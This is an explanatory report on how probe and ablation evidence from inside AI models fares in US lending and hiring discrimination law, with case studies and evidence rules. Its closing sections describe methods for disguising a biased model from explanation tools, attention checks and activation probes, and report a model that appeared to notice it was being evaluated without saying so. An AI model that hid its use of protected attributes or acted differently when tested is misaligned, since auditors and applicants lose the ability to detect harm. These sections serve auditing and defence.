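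The CFPB neither banned nor endorsed such monitoring, but its explanation could make lenders wary of it. It objected that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to examine applicants' protected characteristics and change outcomes that nobody intended. In its view, this can push lenders to treat people differently by race, which the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids.

### What a record of the edit would be worth to a lender

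Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications from small businesses, and the model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Under the old regulation, that gap could have been the start of an impact claim. Under the new one, the CFPB would need evidence that the lender used race or deliberately used a substitute for it.

If the unedited model inferred race from the text and lowered applicants' scores because of it, the lender could not easily describe race as a neutral criterion. A record that engineers had neutralised the model's internal direction for race would help the lender, especially if paired tests showed that race no longer changed decisions.

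The edited model might still mark down applicants from certain postcodes. The lender would then be liable under the new comment only if somebody designed or applied that criterion in order to help or harm a racial group. The edit's main legal value is as evidence against such a purpose, even if it failed to remove race from the model. The rule therefore creates an odd incentive, because a company could get much of the legal benefit from a sincere edit that doesn't work.

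The same record could also prove intent. The lender would lose its defence if a manager had written that the postcodes should stay because they kept Black applicants out. If the manager knew about that effect but kept the postcodes because they predicted missed payments, the lender would argue that knowing about a harm differs from intending it, as the Supreme Court held in *Feeney*.

The word "advantaging" creates another risk. If a lender's documents describe the edit as a way to raise Black applicants' approval rate to 60%, White applicants might claim that the lender designed a criterion to favour others. It would be safer for the lender to strengthen the edit only until race no longer changes the scores in tests on matched applications. This could leave much of the 18-point gap in place, and the new regulation would not require the lender to explain the remaining gap.

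The record would be less useful outside Regulation B. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own disparate-impact rules.

### The challenge to the credit rule

On May 27, 2026, two nonprofits and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB over its Regulation B final rule in the federal district court in Washington (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the CFPB skipped required procedures. They also argue that the appointment of the CFPB's acting director makes the rule invalid.

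Much of the wider dispute concerns a comparison with housing law. The Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, like the credit statute, doesn't mention effects, but the Supreme Court read it in *Inclusive Communities* to allow disparate-impact claims. Critics of the rule see no reason to read the credit statute differently.

The CFPB answers that the housing section contains an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than protected attributes such as race. Appraisers would need that exemption only if the law also covered neutral factors with unequal effects. The CFPB finds nothing in the credit statute that implies the same coverage. Its critics point to a provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. They infer that a violation can be unintentional. The CFPB replies that the provision may only distinguish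 between degrees of intent, such as purposeful and knowing conduct.

Both readings are plausible. Case law leans against the CFPB's but does not settle the question. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The CFPB discounts these rulings because the courts did not closely analyse the statute's wording.

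The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on October 29, this time in Massachusetts, as Rouzer reports. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day, three months after the rule took effect. If a court strikes down the rule or decides that the statute allows impact claims, a lender that stops checking its outcomes now may have to justify today's decisions, and a report on its model's activations would not be enough.

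### What bank examiners look at

Examiners also visit banks to check their compliance with the law, even when nobody has complained. Employers have no equivalent, because the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how lenders test their models. Most of the work they describe concerns a model's inputs and outputs.

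Banks first sort their models by risk. A model that approves loans or sets prices gets more scrutiny than one that affects customers only indirectly. Staff then check whether each of the model's inputs has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure whether it is highly correlated with a protected attribute. A former regulator described red, yellow and green lists of inputs, where red inputs are banned, yellow ones need more analysis and green ones have a clear link to credit. This input review resembles the evidence HUD wanted to accept in 2019, but for high-risk models banks treat it as only the start of the review.

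Banks also test those models for disparate impact. They compare groups' approval rates or average scores and check whether any difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The usual method of estimating customers' race for this test became common after the CFPB described it in a white paper.

One bank used a weaker test. It compared the default rates its model predicted for each racial group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the disparity. Passing this test shows that the model reproduces the historical pattern, but not whether another model could serve the bank as well with a smaller disparity.

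When a model shows a disparity, many banks look for a less discriminatory one. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model after each removal. This method is similar to ablation, but older and cruder. It has one important advantage as evidence, which is that the bank measures whether the removal reduced the disparity rather than inferring this from the input's absence.

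Several interviewees thought the method no longer worked for complex models, and one engineer called it "old school". A likely reason is that inputs overlap, so a model retrained without some of them can recover much of the lost information from the rest. Some banks instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

Examiners expected banks to document this search. A typical memo listed the model's variables, its performance, the test results and any less discriminatory alternatives, with the bank's reasons for adopting or rejecting them. A record of an edit to the model's internals could fit into such a memo if it included approval rates and accuracy before and after the edit. A probe's failure to find race would add little, because the examiner mainly needs to know how large the disparity is and whether the bank could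 reduce it.

The memos were not always evidence of a serious search. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that many banks wanted "a credible performance" of looking for alternatives. Some banks accepted no loss of accuracy. An outside specialist described model builders who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on their measure of performance because the original scored 0.5. The specialist also said that banks may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. An examiner who accepted both practices would let a bank treat a small loss of performance as important only when it came with a smaller disparity.

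Banks that wanted to edit a model's activations would face a further obstacle, because many keep demographic data from their model builders to avoid disparate-treatment claims. A separate team runs the fairness tests, and in some banks the builders can't see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another bank gave its builders an automatic tool for estimating disparities but limited how often they could use it, because repeated use might amount to obtaining demographic information indirectly.

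Engineers who tune an edit by repeatedly checking approval rates by race could breach such a limit. Fitting the edit to invented texts, as Karvonen and Marks did, avoids handling customers' data, but somebody still has to test the result on real applications. Interviewees also said that regulators had not fully approved many newer methods for reducing bias. One engineer's firm had nevertheless used generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, and found them far more effective than removing inputs one at a time.

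According to the interviews, banks did this work mainly because they feared examiners, and they worried less about lawsuits. Testing stopped where examiners showed little interest. Banks mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, partly because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. One lawyer's bank often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data.

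The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators and took place before the 2026 rule. Even before the rule, the CFPB had announced that it would not assess bias on statistical evidence alone, which Black, Bogen and colleagues think essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. The practices they describe may therefore decline. One bank lawyer said the bank wouldn't carry out the review at all without the legal risk.

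### States and cities that ask for outcomes or testing

The logistics company's obligations also depend on where it hires. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate or, if the tool gives scores, compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results by sex, race and combinations of the two.

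In the earlier warehouse example, where the model selected 40% of men and 30% of women, the company would have to publish a ratio of 0.75. Deleting the model's signal for sex would not change that figure, and the company could not publish a probe's failure to find the signal in its place. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the company could comply with the audit law and keep using the model. But a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a disparate-impact claim. Researchers question how well the law works. Black, Bogen and colleagues note that studies have focused on whether employers comply and on weaknesses that might explain the law's lack of effect.

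In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that set out disparate-impact liability under the state's anti-discrimination law, including for automated tools. Employers there can't rely on the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. Evidence from inside a model would have much the same role under these rules as in a federal disparate-impact case.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start. Under such a duty, editing a model's internals could count as one precaution among several. A company that examined its model's activations but never counted who got interviews would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

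California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, offer the clearest route for using evidence from inside a model. Under these rules, evidence of testing or similar efforts to prevent bias, or of the absence of such efforts, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded to them.

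The logistics company could present its edit as a response to a bias test, and its probes as part of the testing. The applicant could answer that the probes examined last year's model, covered only sex, or were not accompanied by a count of interviews. Employers in California must keep data from these systems for four years, so she could ask for the results of any edits the company tried and abandoned.

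## What courts and settlements have examined

Courts and regulators have handled several disputes over software that scores or screens people. In the five below, the evidence about the software mostly concerned its outcomes, its inputs and its designers' choices. None of the five ended on the grounds that the software did not receive race or another protected attribute.

| Dispute | What the software did | Position |
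|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Matched job applicants to vacancies | Pending since 2023 |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Scored prospective tenants | Settled in 2024 |
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Flagged prospective tenants' criminal records | Trial court rejected the housing claims in 2023 |
| Massachusetts Attorney General and Earnest | Helped decide applications to refinance student loans | Settled in 2025 |
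| *United States v. Meta* | Chose who saw housing advertisements | Settled in 2022 |

### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a degree from Morehouse College, and he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform from 2017 on and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

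Workday replied that it only sells software and that the statutes cover employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, and a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

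Lin also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that nobody would seem to be liable unless the vendor counts as an agent.

That reasoning matters for evidence from inside a model because the vendor is usually the one that can examine the activations. If the developer of the warehouse model hid from the logistics company that the model was biased against women, the rejected applicant could sue the developer under Lin's approach. But other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling.

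At this stage the court had no evidence about how the software worked. It had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide whether they supported a plausible claim. In assessing the disparate impact claim, Lin relied on Mobley's rejections by many different employers, the timing of the emails, and his allegations that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. An ablation record could not have ended that claim then, because Workday could not yet contest the facts.

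Workday argued that the intentional-discrimination claims should fail because Mobley had not alleged that he disclosed his race or age, which is close to arguing that the model never saw race. Lin disagreed because Mobley had listed Morehouse and his graduation year, 1995, and the tools could plausibly have inferred his race and age from them. Karvonen and Marks's college test also used Morehouse as one of its cues.

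The judge still dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. But Mobley may ask to restore the claims if discovery produces evidence of intent. An ablation record could then help either side, depending on whether the engineers had acted on what they found.

### One system or many

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join his age claim as a "collective". Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it cannot produce a score. Workday's evidence consisted of excerpts from the plaintiffs'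 depositions, four written answers to the plaintiffs' questions and one declaration.

Workday objected that employers could switch its AI features on or off and that the effects might differ from one employer to another. Lin thought common evidence could show, for the whole group, how the system worked and whether employers' preferences caused any disparity. Members did not all have to be qualified for the job, because the injury in a claim seeking to stop the practice was having to compete on unequal terms. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period covered.

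In July 2025 she also refused to exclude applicants screened by technology that Workday had recently acquired, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The technology came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

The argument about uniformity returned on November 10, 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that two developers built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the features are Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that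 made none of the decisions they challenge". A hearing on class status is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

An internal edit would complicate the defence of a vendor in this position. Suppose Workday had neutralised a direction for race in Candidate Skills Match for every customer. The edit would provide no evidence about Spotlight, which has a different developer and different training data. It would also suggest that a single mechanism had affected applicants to many employers in the same way, which the plaintiffs need to show. Arguing that one edit solved the problem everywhere would therefore weaken any argument by the vendor that its products vary too much for a class action.

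### What Workday had to disclose

The plaintiffs have struggled to get evidence about bias in the software. In May 2025 they asked for the group membership of the people whose data Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday answered that no group membership data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in a discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Without that information, or an estimate of it, engineers could not train a probe on those people's applications or compare selection rates.

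The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In January 2026, two days before their request for class status was due, they were still waiting for Workday's bias audits. Lin's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) notes that they had issued no subpoenas to Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list in October. They had also never filed the arguments Beeler had requested about the audits. Lin postponed the deadline but questioned whether the lawyers could adequately represent so many people.

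In the main ruling, on May 29, 2026, Judge Beeler decided that Workday could withhold its bias tests under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Workday had shown that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business purposes, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

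The ruling covered the testing code and results as well as the data, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers. The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is an engineering product. Beeler accepted the general rule but relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Lin upheld the decision on June 24.

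The plaintiffs did not get applicants' data from Workday either. Workday's contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data. By then the plaintiffs had subpoenaed customers, some of whom said the plaintiffs should ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to resolve the problem together. She did order Workday to hand over reports about its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

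Neither the 2024 dismissal order nor the 2025 certification order mentions activations, probes or ablation. The law firms' accounts of the 2026 ruling do not indicate whether Workday's tests covered the internals of its models.

The logistics company's March test found that its unedited model favoured men. If lawyers had chosen the résumés and used the result to advise the company, then under Beeler's reasoning the company might be able to withhold that result from the rejected applicant. But if the company tells the court that its September edit closed the gap, it is using the March test in its defence. Houston Harbaugh warn that a defendant who relies on favourable test results risks losing privilege over the underlying data. Workday avoided this problem because it had not argued in the case that its tools were unbiased.

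A company therefore can't count on presenting the successful edit while hiding the failed attempts. It could run separate tests for its lawyers and for publication, as the newsletter recommends, but a court might then ask why it should trust the published tests when the company keeps others secret. Beeler's ruling also depends on Workday's arrangements. If engineers tested an edit as part of routine product work, the company would find it harder to claim that they were helping lawyers give advice.

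### California law and signs of illness

On June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs' claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, even for people who live and apply for jobs outside California. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers'. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision.

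This could change the value of Workday's private tests. California's regulations make bias testing relevant evidence, so Workday may want to show the court what testing it did, but it would then face the privilege problem.

Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer, HR Dive reports. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example of such signs. Workday said the claims were false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".

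That response does not fully answer the claim, because an employer may regard continuous employment as a qualification. As in the warehouse example, deleting a general signal for the protected attribute would leave any penalty for career gaps in place. A record of an edit would help Workday more if the engineers had removed the effect of medical leave and then recounted the recommendations.

Lin removed two other additions to the lawsuit, a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

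Workday also argues that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, citing two federal appeals courts in other circuits that limited such claims to existing employees. Lin disagrees. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that she let the impact claims continue in March, and Law360 reports that she refused in July to let Workday appeal the age question immediately. If Workday eventually wins this point, applicants would have to prove intent in federal age claims, and evidence that Workday's tools did not use age would help its defense much more.

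### Two tenant-screening cases

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. The landlord's screening company, SafeRent, gave her a score of 324, but the landlord required 443. She and another Black applicant sued in 2022, alleging that SafeRent's scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

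The plaintiffs did not know the score's formula. Their complaint focused on two design choices: the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and it did not account for applicants' housing vouchers. In July 2023 the court let the main housing claim proceed against SafeRent, even though the company was not the landlord. The Justice Department had filed a statement arguing that the Fair Housing Act applies to screening companies.

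SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. For five years, it cannot provide a score for applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the scoring model. The settlement did not require SafeRent to publish its formula.

The main complaint was that the model didn't account for housing vouchers, which an ablation record would not have shown. If the rent is $2,000 a month and a voucher pays $1,400 of it, a tenant's old credit-card debt is a poor guide to whether the landlord will receive that $1,400. Even if engineers deleted every trace of race from the model, it would still treat the tenant as though she had to pay the full $2,000, because deleting information cannot add the missing fact about the voucher.

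The case against CoreLogic concerned a simpler product called CrimSAFE, which searched criminal records and told landlords whether it had found any that disqualified an applicant. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son, who was severely disabled after an accident, to move into her flat in Connecticut. CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying record without giving the landlord the details. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors later dropped. Among other claims, Arroyo and a fair-housing organisation alleged that the product had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants.

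This case reached trial, so the court learned more about how the product worked. Landlords chose which kinds of offence counted and how far back the search went. In July 2023 the judge ruled that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act because the landlord, not CoreLogic, had made the decision. CoreLogic lost on a separate claim that it had wrongly withheld the son's file from Arroyo. The plaintiffs appealed.

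CoreLogic therefore won its housing defence on the question of who made the decision, not by showing that its filter was blind to race. Workday similarly argues that its customers configure its tools, but Lin has so far distinguished software that carries out an employer's criteria from software that helps to form a judgement. An ablation record would not have helped CoreLogic, because a filter that sorts offences by type and date has no learned representation of race to edit. For a vendor with a learned model, a detailed record could even weaken this defence, because an account of how engineers changed how the model evaluates applicants also shows the vendor's influence on the decision.

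### Earnest and the borrower's school

Earnest, a student-loan company, used software to help decide refinancing applications. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General. One input was the cohort default rate, the share of a school's former students who default on their loans. The Attorney General alleged that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least permanent residence, which created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

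The Attorney General also objected that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on underwriters' past discretionary decisions. A state attorney general can demand a company's documents before suing, so the office could examine inputs and internal practices that a rejected borrower would not normally see. The settlement required Earnest to stop the disputed practices, set up an oversight system for its models, test them regularly and report to the Attorney General.

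Even if engineers had deleted the model's direction for race, it could still have scored a borrower from a school with a 12% default rate below a borrower with the same income and debts from a school with a 4% rate. The automatic refusals would also have continued, because they came from a written rule that editing the model's activations would not have changed. A record of the ablation could have shown some care, but it would not have replaced the outcome testing that the Attorney General said was missing.

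Upstart, another online lender, had already faced questions about using borrowers' schools, and it agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model. Upstart had to decide which schools to treat as minority-serving. *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the notes to a civil-rights publication, quotes its definition as schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group, so a school with 75% Black students would not qualify. Engineers who edit a model's internal direction for race make a similar choice when they decide which schools, names and places should count as signals of race.

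### Meta and the audience for an advertisement

The Justice Department's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, led to the most precise numerical standard of the five. When someone advertises a flat, they choose who is eligible to see the advertisement. Meta's software then predicts which of those people are most likely to respond and shows the advertisement to only some of them. In June 2022 the department alleged that this delivery system relied partly on protected attributes and caused disparate treatment and disparate impact. The department made similar allegations about a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

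Meta settled at once. It agreed to withdraw the lookalike tool for housing advertisements, pay the maximum available penalty of $115,054, and build a system to reduce differences between the eligible audience and the people who saw an advertisement. The settlement called such a difference a variance. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of the people who see the advertisement, the variance for sex is 12%.

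Once enough people have seen an advertisement, Meta's system measures the makeup of that audience and adjusts delivery to bring it closer to the eligible audience. Meta does not ask users for their race, so it estimates the audience's racial makeup from information such as surnames and locations. Under targets announced in January 2023, Meta had until the end of that year to reduce the variance between the two audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered advertisements by sex, and for 81.0% by estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked compliance, so Meta did not have to publish its delivery model.

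Meta could have used an ablation record to answer the allegation that its system relied on sex, but not to meet the target. If engineers deleted the signal for sex and the system still chose people who often looked at home-furnishing pages, women might remain 62% of those who saw the advertisement, leaving the variance at 12%, above the limit.

The measure takes the eligible audience as given, so it misses any skew that comes from the advertiser's own targeting. If an advertiser's choices produced an eligible audience that was 80% men, and 80% of the people who saw the advertisement were men, the variance would be zero. Separate limits on how advertisers can target housing advertisements have to address that skew.

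## How a court or auditor could test the evidence

The logistics company's own engineers wrote its technical report, so the rejected applicant will want someone else to check it. In a US federal court, a judge must first decide whether an expert may present the report. Regulators and private auditors don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence, but they could usefully ask the questions a judge would ask.

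### Expert evidence under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the party offering it shows that it probably meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Rulemakers wrote this standard of proof into the rule in 2023. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts such rules, reports that many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

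In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judging a method: whether anyone can test it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, whether it has passed peer review, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this approach from scientists to engineers and other technical experts. Judges can give the factors different weights or use others.

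The wording of the company's claim determines whether it can be tested. "The model has no concept of sex" is close to untestable, because if one probe fails to find the concept, another still might. An opposing expert could quickly disprove a false claim that "changing the name, pronouns and clubs on résumés like these changes fewer than 1% of recommendations" by making those changes and counting how many recommendations change.

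The error rate is the report's weakest point. A court would want to know how often the method clears a model that does use sex in its decisions. Researchers could find out by building models they know to be biased, including some that are biased indirectly, and counting how many the method catches. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable exercise, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. Agents with a tool for translating activations into text did better than agents without it. Karvonen and Marks measured how far their edit narrowed gaps, but not how often such an edit would wrongly reassure an auditor.

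There are also no standards for ablating a direction comparable to the published protocols that laboratories follow when they compare DNA samples. The engineer who runs the test chooses the texts, layers, probes and pass mark.

The report would do better on peer review. LEACE, for example, appeared at a major machine-learning conference, which supports its theorem, but the reviewers never saw the company's model. The methods are also only partly accepted. Researchers routinely use ablation to study networks, but they disagree about how much they can infer when an ablation changes nothing.

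A judge can admit part of an expert's report and exclude the rest. Under *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a court may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The company's expert could probably testify that the engineers neutralised a direction and that a given share of paired tests then came out the same. A judge should be much less willing to let the expert add that the model cannot discriminate. The applicant's expert would face the same limit when testifying about a successful probe.

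Juries can decide disparate-treatment claims for damages under Title VII, but judges decide disparate-impact claims. Judges often apply Rule 702 less strictly when there is no jury to mislead, so the report might be easiest to admit in disparate-impact cases, where it proves least.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 plainly covers an expert who uses AI, but not AI output that a party offers without an expert. Suppose the company bought an automated auditing program and asked a personnel manager to read its conclusion to the jury. The manager might not know how the program worked.

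The advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony when a witness gave it. The proposal was open for public comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed a rule yet. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the proposal forward.

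The committee did keep a revised draft, which Furman sets out. It now covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and would normally require an expert. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

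The proposed rule may never take effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper from LCJ, a group that lobbies on court rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing rules are mostly enough because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap only where non-expert witnesses repeat an AI system's conclusions.

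The logistics company would almost certainly call an expert, so Rule 702 would govern its report whatever happens to Rule 707. Rule 707 would not usually matter for the hiring model's "reject" either, because the parties would be disputing that decision, not offering it as an expert opinion. That could change if the company used the model's low score to prove that the applicant was less qualified.

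The draft's explanatory note has no legal force, but it has a sensible list of things for a judge to check, including whether the system's training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators can examine it. Under the note, courts would usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. The committee was therefore willing to accept good results in place of an explanation. If the logistics company explained the model's internals but offered no results from real applicants, it would be asking the court to do the reverse.

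### True statements that can mislead

A company could mislead a court with a report in which every sentence is true. The simplest way is to run many tests and describe the best one. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 54%, where guessing would give 50%, and the engineers test it on 400 résumés. Bad luck will bring it down to 50% or lower about 6% of the time. If they try 20 combinations of layer and probe, each equally accurate and tested on separate résumés, the chance that at least one does no better than guessing is

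1 − 0.94^20 ≈ 0.71

The company could then truthfully report that a probe at layer 23 failed to detect sex. A reader who didn't know about the other 19 attempts would give that result far too much weight.

The choice of résumés can have a larger effect. Suppose the applicant's sex changes the model's decision on one in five borderline résumés and never on strong or weak ones. If 40% of real applicants are borderline, sex changes the decision for 8% of all applicants. In a test set where only 5% are borderline, the rate would be 1%. This can happen without the company intending it, because engineers who collect clear examples of good and bad applicants will end up with few borderline ones.

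The edit may also run in the test but not in the warehouse's hiring system. A technician might switch off the code that applies it because it slows the service, or a backup server might never have had that code. If an employer rents its model from a vendor, the vendor may replace the model without telling the employer, and the old direction may mean nothing in the new model.

A careful report can also be accurate about the résumés it covers but omit other applications that matter. A company might test its model on English résumés of one or two pages, then receive scanned forms, résumés in Spanish and long answers to questions about availability for night shifts. Those answers could reveal a great deal about applicants' childcare responsibilities.

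### Explanations designed to hide an attribute

In some experiments, researchers deliberately disguise a biased model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. Both tools alter an input many times and record how the output changes to estimate how much each piece of information matters. The altered inputs often look unlike any real person's record. The researchers therefore built a program that decided by race alone when a record looked realistic and used a harmless feature when it looked artificial.

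The researchers tested this on records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS data. LIME ranked race as the most important feature for every defendant when the biased model was undisguised. Once they added the disguise, LIME ranked race first for no defendant, even though the program still decided real cases by race. The disguise was less effective against SHAP but still often worked.

This attack doesn't carry over directly to ablation, because LIME and SHAP look only at inputs and outputs, while ablation changes the model's activations. But a dishonest vendor could use the same trick against any test the model can detect. Paired tests are vulnerable if the tester submits invented résumés or sends near-identical pairs one after another. Even an honest vendor's model may detect that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases, which they checked by other methods, where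 Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't mention this. It is unknown whether such a belief changes hiring decisions, but a tester can reduce the risk by mixing altered copies of real applications into the ordinary queue.

Researchers have also fooled methods that look inside a network. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to rely on words that reveal gender while giving those words low attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each word. People who saw the altered weights concluded that gender had not affected the predictions.

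In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) attacked probes that use a language model's activations to detect harmful requests. By optimising the inputs, they could often reduce the share of harmful requests the probes caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database code, disguising the activations reduced the model's performance.

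These probes looked for harmful requests rather than an applicant's sex, and ordinary applicants don't optimise their résumés to fool a probe. The result still matters for ablation evidence because it shows that activations can change greatly while behaviour stays nearly the same. A developer trying to pass an audit could train the model to store an applicant's sex in a form the agreed probe can't read. The developer would find it harder to pass a test that counts the model's decisions on real applications, because any harmful bias would show up in those decisions.

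### What an outsider needs to see

An outside expert can run paired tests without seeing inside the model, as long as the company lets the expert submit applications and see the answers. To check the edit, the expert needs much more access, either to the model's weights (its stored numbers) or at least to a way to run the model and read and change its activations. The expert also needs the deployed configuration (the written instructions, the edit, the cutoff and any later steps), because a change to any of these can change who gets an interview.

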